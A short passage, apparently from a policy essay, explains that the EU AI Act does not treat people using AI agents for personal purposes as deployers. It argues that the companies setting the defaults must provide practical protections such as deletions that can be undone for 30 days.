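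They also work less well for people using agents at home. The AI Act doesn't treat someone using AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer, so there is no employer to train them or limit their workload. The same person may choose the settings, approve the action and suffer the loss. The company that sets the defaults then has to provide most of the practical protection, for instance by making deletions reversible for 30 days.
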